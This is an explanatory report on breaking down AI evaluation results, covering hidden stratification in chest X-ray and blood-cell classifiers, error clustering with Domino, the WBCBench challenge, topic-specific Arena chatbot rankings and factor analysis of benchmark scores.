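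They applied the method to US census data. When a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, the information recorded about each person explained much of the gap in accuracy between racial and ethnic groups. It generally did not explain the gap when the model predicted who had public health insurance.

T can be zero even when the model is not good enough. Suppose the model gets 60% of the unclear cases right and a better one could get 80%. Switching would raise accuracy by 12 points in group B but only 4 in group A, because group B has more unclear cases. The old model's weakness therefore hurts group B more, even though T is zero.

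Unrepresentative data can also hide a problem completely. If ill people in group B see a doctor less often than ill people in group A, fewer of them will appear in the medical records. A model that fits those records as well as possible will underestimate illness in group B, and measuring its accuracy for each group on the same records will not reveal the mistake. To detect it, the tester needs to know how people came to be in the data.

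For the same reason, the gaps in *Gender Shades* alone could not prove that the programs were worse for darker-skinned women than they had to be. The second test is better evidence, because Microsoft's error rate for these women fell from 20.8% to 1.5% on the same portraits. Unless the company had fitted its program to the benchmark, almost all of the original gap was avoidable.

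## Subclasses that the labels miss in medical images

Buolamwini and Gebru chose their groups before testing, which works only if the tester already suspects where the problem is. In medical images, a program may fail on a kind of patient that nobody thought to label. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A class such as "lung cancer" contains tumours that look different and carry different risks, much as lymphocytes turned out to include T cells and B cells. If the labels don't separate these tumours, good results on the common ones can hide poor results on a rare and dangerous one.

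### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and is in little danger, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a neural network that followed a 2017 design. Its developer had trained it on CXR-14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. CXR-14 has no label for drains, so the radiologist labelled them by hand in the test images. Of the collapsed lungs in those images, 80% had a drain.

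The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a collapsed lung than to a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. When it flagged a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time if the X-ray showed a drain and 60% if not. Even at a threshold so low that it wrongly flagged half of the X-rays without a collapsed lung, it missed 15% of the collapsed lungs without a drain and 1% of those with one.

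Suppose a program flags every X-ray that shows a drain, whether or not the lung has collapsed. The test set has 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 80 of them with drains, and 1,000 other X-rays, 20 of them with drains. The program classifies 1,060 of the 1,100 X-rays correctly, or 96%, and finds 80% of the collapsed lungs, but it misses all 20 patients whose collapsed lungs are untreated. A larger test set from the same hospitals would only give a more precise estimate of the misleading 96%.

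The real network had learned something about lungs, because its AUC on cases without drains was well above 0.5. The drains may not explain the whole gap, since untreated collapses are often small and radiologists commonly miss them too.

At least one later program appears to have avoided the problem. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial program trained to detect 124 findings, including drains. Its AUC for an ordinary collapsed lung was 0.981, and it did no worse on patients without a drain, within the study's margin of 0.05. This evidence is limited because the company ran the study, only 65 of these cases had no drain, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. But the program's AUC fell most for patients who were not upright, the only one of the four subgroups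 without a training label. That fits the idea that labelling a subclass helps, although a collapsed lung is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

Developers can also remove the shortcut. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two systems that reached an AUC above 0.94 on a set of X-rays without drains.

### Three ways to find a missing category

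Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such subclasses. In one, experts list them in advance and label the test images accordingly. This showed that a program that detected 98% of 643 hip fractures detected only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. The method is slow, and it can't find a subclass that the experts leave out. New treatments can also make an old list obsolete by changing what X-rays look like.

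Inspecting errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, takes less work because only suspected subclasses need labels. But someone has to notice a pattern in the errors, and a rare subclass may produce too few errors to show one.

An algorithm can also sort the images into clusters whose error rates can then be compared. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for X-rays of collapsed lungs, using the network's internal description of each image. Drains appeared in 84% of the X-rays in the cluster with few errors and 17% of those in the cluster with many, so a doctor comparing the two would probably have spotted the difference. The method failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The network did much worse on worn joints than on abnormal X-rays in general, but worn joints made up similar shares of the two clusters, 12% and 8%.

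The study tested how much of such differences chance could explain, using everyday photographs in 20 classes with five subclasses each, such as dolphins within marine mammals. Accuracy on the worst subclass could be more than 30 points lower than on its class as a whole. Randomly shuffling the subclass labels reduced the variance between subclasses by 66% on average, so chance could explain only about a third of it.

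### How Domino groups a model's errors

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a clustering method that works in three steps.

1. A separate model, trained on images paired with text, converts each test image into a list of numbers. Images with similar content get similar lists. The same model can also convert a phrase into a list, which makes it possible to compare words with images.

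2. An algorithm sorts the images into groups. It assumes that each group has its own typical images, correct labels and predictions, and looks for the groups that best fit the data. How well an image fits a group depends on the product

   P(group) × P(image | group) × [P(label | group) × P(prediction | group)]^γ

Here P(image | group) is how likely such an image is in that group, and the other terms work the same way. The algorithm alternates between assigning images to groups and recalculating what is typical of each group. A higher γ favours groups that share one kind of mistake over groups that look alike. For example, one group might contain X-rays without drains that are labelled "collapsed lung" but predicted to be "normal".

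3. Domino averages the lists of numbers in a group and subtracts the average for the whole class, which leaves what is distinctive about the group. It then picks the phrase whose list matches this best, ideally something like "no chest drain".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 tasks, each with a known group that had a high error rate. They had created these weak groups by making a subclass rare in training, linking it to a misleading clue or giving it wrong labels. Domino found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. When Domino finds no weak group, a tester therefore has little reason to think that none exists.

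The method can still find problems that a standard breakdown misses. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used a version of Domino on a chest X-ray model and found groups on which the model's accuracy was below 60%, compared with around 90% for most groups. Breakdowns by age, sex and other recorded attributes had not revealed any group with accuracy that low. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also notes that clinically important failures do not always match the information available to developers.

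In the same study, the method had a more dramatic result on skin lesions, finding a group of 738 images that the model classified with 5% accuracy. Only 17 of them showed cancer, so nearly all the errors were false alarms. This result calls for caution because the method groups images partly by the model's prediction, and it may simply have collected harmless lesions that the model labeled as cancer. A doctor would still need to know what those lesions had in common.

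Adding other data to the images helps only in some cases. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) trained collapsed-lung classifiers to be misled by medical devices, then used an extended version of Domino to look for the group they classified poorly. Of the ten images that best represented a cluster, an average of 5.7 belonged to that group when the method used images alone, and 6.4 when it also used data recorded with the X-ray. Without clustering, the figure was equivalent to 4.7. In another experiment, with wrong labels in the training data, the recorded data alone produced no valid cluster in more than half of the runs.

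### Whether people can use the clusters

Someone still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this, using 15 computer science students and a network that detected objects in everyday photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and described where the network seemed to fail. The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was more than 20 points lower than its accuracy for that object in general.

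| Source of the photographs | Photographs matching the description, out of 20 | Correct descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 12.9 | 73 |
| PlaneSpot, another clustering method | 12.8 | 49 |
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35 |

Domino clearly helped, but the difference between PlaneSpot and random errors could be due to chance. The students found both methods' clusters easier to describe than random errors, but the easily described clusters were no more likely to be informative. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for clusters in general. An algorithm that selects errors can group 20 photographs of trains in the snow that the network missed, even if the network detects most other trains in the snow.

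The students also often disagreed. Three of them saw each cluster, and they all gave the same description for only 10 of the 40 clusters and three different descriptions for 12. Laboratories that disagreed about band neutrophils at least shared a name for what they were counting. A cluster may also contain more than one problem. *CB-SLICE* (2026) gives the example of a model that does badly on blond men, among whom young men and men with rosy cheeks may be distinct groups.

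Anyone using these tools should therefore treat a description as a guess and test it on new images before collecting more training data or restricting the program's use.

### Dyes and error clusters

Ehrlich's dyes colour the granules of an eosinophil whether the patient has asthma, worms or no disease. The categories are the same for every patient, so a doctor can compare counts between patients and over time. Domino's clusters depend on the tested model's predictions. If the developer retrains the model, its errors will change, and a cluster may vanish or form around something else. So two models' cluster reports cannot be compared the way two patients' blood counts can.

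An error cluster can still lead to a lasting category. Once a radiologist has marked every X-ray as showing a drain or not, anyone can test another program on the same two groups. Seah and colleagues tested a newer program on patients without drains and found that the gap had gone, but the category was still just as usable. Error clusters are more useful for deciding which labels to add than for reporting results in a published table.

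*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) groups X-rays without using any model's predictions, which brings its method closer to Ehrlich's dyes. The method splits each image into patterns ranging from broad shading to fine detail, measures the strength of each, and groups images with similar profiles. For three network designs, differences in AUC between these groups were consistently larger than between random groups of the same sizes with the same share of sick patients, and sometimes nearly twice as large. A hospital could keep the same groups when it replaced its model, which it couldn't do with Domino's clusters. But a doctor would not recognise a particular balance of coarse and fine detail as a type of patient, and would still have to find out whether it came from the scanner, the processing or the disease.

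### WBCBench 2026 and the macro-averaged F1 score

AI programs can also do the differential count itself. *WBCBench 2026* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a challenge in which 101 teams submitted valid results for sorting white blood cells into 13 types. Five specialists labelled the 55,012 images, which came from 493 patients at one institution. No patient appeared in both the training and test images, so a program could not benefit from having seen other cells from the same person.

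Half of the 16,477 test images showed segmented neutrophils, while only 15 showed plasma cells and two showed prolymphocytes, an immature form of lymphocyte. Plain accuracy would have made the rare types almost irrelevant. The organisers instead ranked teams by an average of the F1 scores for each type. F1 combines precision, the share of cells given a label that really are of that type, with recall, the share of cells of that type that the program finds:

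F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a program classifies 95 neutrophils and 5 blasts. It finds one blast and calls the other 99 cells neutrophils, so its accuracy is 96%. For blasts, precision is 1 because the only cell it called a blast was a blast, but recall is 0.2, so F1 is 0.33. For neutrophils, F1 is 0.98. The macro-average F1 is 0.66, which is a much better warning than the accuracy that the program could miss leukaemia.

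The same thing could happen on the challenge's own test set. A program that labeled all 203 cells of the four rarest types as segmented neutrophils and classified every other cell correctly would have an accuracy of 98.8% but a macro-averaged F1 of only 0.69.

The winning team scored 0.777 and the median team 0.656. The ten best teams did very well on common types and much worse on several rare ones.

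| Cell type | Test images | Average F1 of the ten best teams |
|---|---|---|
| Segmented neutrophils | 8,188 | 0.984 |
| Lymphocytes | 4,269 | 0.960 |
| Eosinophils | 492 | 0.968 |
| Blasts | 902 | 0.871 |
| Band neutrophils | 138 | 0.423 |
| Plasma cells | 15 | 0.150 |
| Prolymphocytes | 2 | 0.590 |

Rarity only partly explains the scores, since programs did better on 492 eosinophils than on 902 blasts. The low score for bands may partly reflect the labels, because human experts also disagree about which cells are bands.

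The macro-average has a serious drawback here because it gives two prolymphocytes as much weight as 8,188 segmented neutrophils. Among the ten best teams, F1 for prolymphocytes ranged from 0 to 1. A change of that size moves the overall score by 1/13, or 0.077, which is more than the gap between first and seventh place. The winning team built a separate classifier for prolymphocytes, which made sense under these rules, but it was tested on only two cells. Leaving out types with too few cells to measure, or collecting more cells of those types, would have made the ranking more reliable.

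The organisers also degraded about two-thirds of the test images by adding blur and noise, cropping them or changing their colour and brightness. Tian and colleagues concluded that rare types and types that look alike caused more trouble than degradation alone. But they did not publish separate scores for clean and degraded images, so it is hard to judge how much the degradation mattered.

### Rankings on images from other laboratories

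Real differences between laboratories can lower a model's performance much more than a ranking on familiar images would suggest. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) compared 15 encoders, which are models that turn an image into a list of numbers. For each encoder, they trained a simple classifier to recognise five white cell types in the Acevedo image set. They then tested the classifier on other Acevedo images and on three image sets from other sources.

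| Encoder | Acevedo | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L, for blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| RedDino, for red blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DINOv2-B, for general images | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |

The figures are macro-averaged F1 scores. DinoBloom-L ranked first of the 15 encoders on Acevedo but tenth on MLL23, where RedDino came first despite its focus on red cells. First place on Acevedo meant little, because all 15 encoders scored between 0.980 and 0.997. DinoBloom-L also ranked first on Matek, so the rankings on MLL23 and Matek differed too.

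On MLL23, the closely related DinoBloom-B recognised only 16% of lymphocytes and misclassified 57% as neutrophils, whereas DINOv2-B recognised 82%. If a patient had 60% neutrophils and 30% lymphocytes, DinoBloom-B's errors on lymphocytes alone would change the count to about 77% neutrophils and 5% lymphocytes, which could look like a bacterial infection. The classifiers' confidence scores also gave little warning of errors. They almost exactly matched accuracy on Acevedo, but differed from it by about 35 percentage points on average on the other sets.

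The cause is uncertain. DinoBloom's developers had trained it on MLL23 images, among others, so such images were new only to the classifier, not to the encoder. Sharma and Tapadiva ran DinoBloom-L below its default resolution, but it still ranked below RedDino at the default. Artificial changes in stain colour did not reproduce the failure.

That last result matters for WBCBench, which used artificial changes to imitate differences between scanners and settings. The winning team combined DinoBloom-B with two other encoders and trained the system further, so it may handle such differences better than DinoBloom-B did on MLL23. Testing it on blood films from a second hospital would show whether it does.

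## Splitting a chatbot leaderboard by topic

Chatbot rankings change with the subject of the questions, just as the ranking of the blood-cell encoders changed from one laboratory's images to the next. One of the best-known chatbot rankings combines questions on hundreds of subjects in proportions that nobody chose.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena, called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena until January 2026, is a public website for comparing chatbots. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models that the website has picked. The visitor votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. Arena's *FAQ* adds that votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking.

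Models meet different opponents, so a plain share of wins would favour those that met weak ones. Arena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a rating R:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer finds the ratings that make the observed votes most likely. A chatbot rated 400 points above another has 10 to 1 odds of beating it, and one rated 100 points above wins 64% of the time.

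The leading models' scores are very close. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reported that only 50 points separated first place from fiftieth in May 2026. It put the leader's chance of beating the fiftieth model at 53%, but the formula gives 57% for a 50-point gap. Because many models are this hard to tell apart, Arena publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose error bars lie entirely above its own.

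### Sorting 135,634 votes into topics

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. LMArena had released the data with broad tags such as mathematics and code, so the researchers built finer topics in several steps.

A small language model, GPT-5 mini, first described each prompt in 12 to 20 English words, covering the subject and what the user wanted. Without this step, prompts might have been grouped by wording instead of meaning. Another model turned each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, as Domino does with images.

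The researchers then grouped the embeddings with k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts data into a chosen number of clusters, k. The algorithm starts with k centres and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing.

Jung and colleagues set the number of clusters, k, to 400. GPT-5 mini named each cluster after being shown examples from the cluster and similar ones from outside it. A larger model, GPT-5.2, grouped the clusters under broader headings, but some headings were much more general than others at the same level. The researchers therefore added 10% of the higher-level categories by hand and moved 13% of the clusters. They ended up with 8 broad, 53 middle and 400 fine categories.

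Unlike Domino's clusters, these topics depend only on the prompts, so they are the same for every chatbot. But researchers still have to choose k, the number of topics. Jung and colleagues tried six values from 100 to 600. Larger values gave more specific topics, but the chance that two models' results overlapped rose almost linearly with k.

Most of the fine categories are too small to rank 53 models, though they are useful for finding out what people ask. Each model had about 3,700 contests on average, excluding ties, or roughly 70 per middle category and 9 per fine one. For a model that wins half its contests, the standard error is about 6 percentage points with 70 contests and 16 points with 9.

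### How rankings changed between topics

About 30% of the prompts were about programming and software development, probably because many of the site's visitors are developers. More than 1,000 were simple greetings such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of the contests with these greetings, compared with 72.5% in the whole dataset, even though the answers often hardly differed. In another 205 prompts, users asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry".

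Jung and colleagues ranked the models by win rate in each middle category and compared each ranking with the overall one. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Category | Correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | over 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
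| Web frontend (the visible part of websites) | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

Chance lowers these correlations somewhat, especially in small categories. But the ranking for data processing and analysis differed enough from the overall ranking to matter to a buyer. Three of Anthropic's eight Claude models were in the top five for this category but none was in the overall top 20, so a company that tried only the overall top 20 for its data work would have missed all three.

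The largest deviation for a single model was in mathematics. Minimax-m1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, won 138 contests and lost 30, a win rate of 82%. It ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics. The largest of many deviations is usually partly due to luck, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes a similar selection effect for the model at the top of a leaderboard. With 53 models and 53 middle categories, there are about 2,800 combinations, so the Bonferroni correction would require a difference of about 4.3 standard errors. Minimax-m1's difference exceeded 8 standard errors, so its strength in mathematics was real, though 82% may slightly overstate it.

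A chatbot can win votes in mathematics without getting the answer right. Jung and colleagues had two language models check the answers to problems with a definite solution, and kept the 2,143 contests on which the two agreed. When only one answer was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time. When both were correct, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, perhaps because they preferred one style of explanation. Minimax-m1 ranked fourth for correctness, so style doesn't explain all of its success. But a developer who needs correct answers should ask for an accuracy score in mathematics, because votes can't provide one however they are sorted.

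### Whether the topics are stable

To test whether their results depended on the particular clustering, Jung and colleagues ran the procedure twice for each of the six values of k. In each run, they identified the 20% of middle categories whose rankings differed most from the overall ranking and the 20% that differed least. They checked whether the same prompts fell into these two groups across runs. Agreement was 86%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71.

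Kappa adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two published figures imply a chance agreement of about 52%, close to what two groups of similar size would produce. This suggests the comparison left out prompts from the categories in between, where runs might have agreed less.

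Two runs can count as agreeing in the 86% figure even if they put the same question in different categories. For example, one run might put a question about mortgage payments under mathematics and another might put it under personal finance, and they would still agree if both categories had unusual rankings. The band neutrophil survey was a stricter test because laboratories had to give the same cell the same name. The chatbot result is good evidence that certain kinds of prompt produce unusual rankings, but it doesn't show that another run would produce the same 53 categories.

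Arena's categories have changed too. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reported a sharp fall in the share of "instruction following" prompts. It fell mainly because the company had replaced the language model that assigned the labels. On a small test set, the new model's precision was 0.89, up from 0.57, but its recall was 0.70, down from 0.89. If a fifth of all prompts truly belonged in the category, the old model would have put about 31% of prompts in it and the new one about 16%, so the category's share would have halved even if users had kept asking the same things.

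According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in October 2025 the company also removed from its coding category prompts that only looked like code. It applied the new rule to old votes too, so that results from before and after the change remained comparable.

### How weights decide the winner

Suppose model X scores 90% on coding and 60% on writing, while model Y scores 70% and 85%.

| Model | Coding (%) | Writing (%) | Overall with 30% coding (%) | Overall with 70% coding (%) |
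|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 60 | 69 | 81 |
| Y | 70 | 85 | 80.5 | 74.5 |

Y leads by 11.5 points in the first mix and X leads by 6.5 in the second. They tie when coding makes up about 56% of the test. Each overall ranking is correct for someone whose work has that mix. Arena's mix depends on who visits the site and what they ask, so a publisher or a software company has little reason to use the same mix.

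### Winning every topic but losing overall

Weights matter only when each model is better at something. If A beats B in every category of a fixed test, A must also have the higher overall score. With aₖ and bₖ as their scores in category k, the difference between their overall scores is

Σ wₖ(aₖ − bₖ)

Every difference in brackets is positive, and the weights can't be negative and add up to 1, so the sum is positive as well.

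This proof requires both models to have the same topic weights, which may not be true on a site where the questions keep changing. Here are two invented models that each took part in 1,000 contests.

| Model | Coding contests won | Writing contests won | All contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 400 of 800 (50%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) |
| W | 90 of 200 (45%) | 600 of 800 (75%) | 690 of 1,000 (69%) |

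V has the higher win rate in both topics, but W is 13 points ahead overall because most of its contests were in writing, where both models win more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If the two topics are weighted equally, V leads by 65% to 60%.

Arena's method makes a reversal this large unlikely among models that are on the site at the same time. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the site picks pairs of models without regard to who is asking, so those models should get similar mixes of prompts. Arena also gives less weight to each vote on a pair that is compared often. But this weighting doesn't adjust for topic, and the mix of topics changes over time as models are added and removed.

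In March 2026, for example, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-to-one chats into contests, and in May it began counting those votes. These contests include more long, difficult and coding prompts than the others. A model that left the site before March would have faced fewer such prompts than a newer rival. A fair comparison would require calculating both models' results by topic and then giving each topic the same weight for both models.

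### Letting users set the weights

Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose their own topic weights. On the left of the screen, users select the topics they need from a tree and can give some of them extra weight. They can also read example prompts to check what a topic contains. On the right, the tool ranks the models for that selection and uses colours to show each model's win rate in each topic. The ranking updates as soon as the user changes a weight.

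Ten people tried the tool in 45-minute interviews. All had developed or evaluated AI models, and they included engineers, a credit analyst and a university lecturer. Each had to choose the best of ten models for a job such as customer service or tutoring.

Topic names alone were often not enough to judge relevance. One participant found that a broad category that seemed relevant to the task contained several irrelevant subcategories. Another, who was choosing a model for teaching mathematics, left out topics too advanced for the students. One person who had considered Claude Opus the best model found that Gemini Pro did better on the selected topics.

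Some participants were careful about small samples. One ignored the model Kimi's 100% win rate in mathematics education because it came from so few contests, and another added related topics to get more votes. Two participants gave a topic double weight. Another instead made a mental allowance for a weakness in comparing decimals, reasoning that students could do that themselves.

The study shows that experienced people can use such a tool sensibly, but not that it leads them to better models. It had no comparison group using an ordinary leaderboard, and nobody tested the chosen models in the participants' work. A useful follow-up would have one group use the tool and another use an ordinary leaderboard to choose models for the same job, then measure how well those models did it.

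Jung and colleagues also warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases. A team that already wanted model X could raise the weight of coding above 56% and present the result as an objective comparison. This would be harder if the team had to write down its weights before seeing the ranking.

### The case for one shared ranking

A shared ranking uses all the votes, so it is more precise than a ranking for one topic. Users also don't have to choose weights when they don't yet know what they will ask. For topics such as home maintenance, where the correlation exceeds 0.93, a separate ranking would add little.

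Haghtalab and colleagues want to keep a single list but change how it treats large minorities. In their example, 60% of users rank six chatbots in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The Bradley–Terry ranking follows the majority, so if people try only the top three, the minority will try the three models they like least. Moving f into the top three would let everyone try their favourite.

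They build on a rule called local stability. If a list contains the top k models, no more than 1/k of users should prefer any single model outside the list to every model on it. In the example, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, which is more than the permitted third. The rule protects groups of users without anyone having to define the groups or sort their prompts, so it avoids the problems of choosing categories.

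Applying the rule is harder. Haghtalab and colleagues describe another set of users whose votes give exactly the same results for each pair of models, but whose favourites are all a, b or c. The site therefore needs several votes from the same person to detect whether a large group prefers a model that isn't on the list. The guarantee they prove for their method of choosing a top k is also weak, since it allows roughly 16/k of users to prefer a missing model, which is more than all of them for a top ten. The method did much better in experiments based partly on LMArena votes. But even if a list represents everyone, a particular user still can't tell from it which of its models to choose.

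Moondra and colleagues analysed the same LMArena data and concluded that language mattered much more than the type of task for splitting the rankings. Rankings for individual languages fitted the votes far better than the overall ranking did, while rankings for tasks such as coding or creative writing fitted only slightly better.

However, the comparison is unfair to tasks because the researchers tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to calculate it. Some of their groups had as few as 50 votes on 52 models. A ranking based on so few votes can fit chance variation as if it were real preference, and this happens much less in a task category with thousands of votes. Testing each ranking on votes left out of the calculation would show how much language really matters.

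Some conclusions hold for every topic. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calculated error bars for models' ranks within categories of the same data. Amazon's Nova-pro stayed in the lower ranks in every category, even allowing for chance, so a single ranking across all topics is enough to rule out a model like that.

In August 2026, Arena added separate rankings for code, chat and office work to its leaderboard for AI agents and kept the overall ranking. Among other requirements, each category had to be easy to understand and have enough data for a reliable ranking. Tasks can belong to more than one category, and 69% of them counted as office work, so it is not surprising that Claude Opus 5 (High) led both the office-work and overall rankings. Someone looking for an agent to chat with would learn more from the chat ranking, where Claude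 Opus 4.7 (High) was third among thirteen selected models despite being eighth overall.

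## Whether AI abilities vary separately: twelve benchmarks and one common factor

Arena's ranking for home maintenance was almost the same as its overall ranking. If most category rankings are this close to the overall one, a long table of category scores mostly repeats the same information. This is the best argument against breaking results down, and considerable evidence supports it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs.

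### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast scores rise with capability. The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense with a slope of 1. GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, should score 83% on WinoGrande, and GPT-5 at its high setting, with 2.65, should score 93%. A computer calculated the values that brought the expected scores closest to 1,324 real ones.

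A shared scale is useful because many models have no tests in common. Old models would score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, and new models get nearly everything right on the oldest. The scale also predicts a result outside the benchmarks, namely how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. Capability on this scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

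Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models scored higher than the scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. But the scale's one number per model still accounted for a large share of the variation, 81% on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

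### How factor analysis works

Ho and colleagues assumed a single capability. Factor analysis can test how many capabilities are needed to explain the scores. The method goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a common cause, general intelligence. A factor is an unobserved quantity like this that researchers infer from how scores rise and fall together.

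The researcher first converts every score into standard deviations above or below the benchmark's average. With one factor, a model's score on benchmark j is then

zⱼ = λⱼf + eⱼ

Here f is the model's level on the common factor, and the loading λⱼ measures how strongly benchmark j depends on it. The remainder eⱼ covers what is specific to that benchmark, including chance. If the benchmarks share only this factor, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Two benchmarks that correlate more strongly than the product of their loadings must have something else in common, such as a second factor.

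To decide how many factors to keep, researchers usually calculate the eigenvalues of the table of correlations. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation lies along one combination of benchmarks, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks. Twelve unrelated benchmarks would have twelve eigenvalues of 1. If every pair correlated at 0.79, the largest eigenvalue would be 1 + 11 × 0.79, or about 9.7, and the other eleven would be 0.21 each.

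Factor analysis can also provide evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with a history quiz. If all three correlate equally, the scores are no evidence that mathematical ability is separate from a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

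### Four benchmarks of paid work

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied this check to four "economic" benchmarks, meant to represent professional work. In GDPval, judges compare the quality of work on professional tasks. Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests command-line work, and in τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking an agent uses tools to help simulated customers. Eight other benchmarks cover science, general knowledge, coding, long documents and following instructions.

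The scores came from the independent tester Artificial Analysis on 6 July 2026. Zhu's dataset has 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

Every pair of the twelve benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix was 9.53, which accounts for 79% of the total variation, and the second was only 0.91.

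Zhu had decided in advance to use parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the corresponding eigenvalues from tables of random numbers of the same size. The limits were 1.79 for the first eigenvalue and 1.57 for the second. Only one factor passed, so the economic benchmarks did not have a separate factor. A clearly separate economic ability would have produced one. If correlations had been 0.79 within the four economic benchmarks and within the other eight, but only 0.3 between the two groups, the second eigenvalue would have been about 2.6, above the 1.57 limit.

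Zhu also reports that the first factor accounts for 74.5% of the common variance, the variation that the benchmarks share. Zhu had to extract three factors to calculate this share, because a single factor would account for 100% by definition, but parallel analysis supported only one. The three factors' sizes were 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, and 7.79 is 74.5% of the total. The 79% is a better guide to how much one number can capture, because it doesn't depend on how many factors are extracted.

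When the analysis used three factors and adjusted for release date, all four economic benchmarks loaded most strongly on the same factor. However, AA-Omniscience, a general-knowledge test that penalises invented answers, also loaded most strongly on that factor. Its loading was 0.69, higher than those of the two customer-service tests (0.50 and 0.54). "Economic" would therefore be a doubtful name for this factor even if the evidence for it were stronger.

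### Predicting a missing score

A second test in the same paper suggests the opposite. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. Each prediction was for a model that Zhu had left out when fitting the method.

The three factors did better, reducing the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where a benchmark's total variance is 1. The average accounted for 77% of the variation, and the factors raised this to 81%. On a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error would fall from 7.1 to 6.5 points. So the extra factors add some information, but a buyer would hardly notice it.

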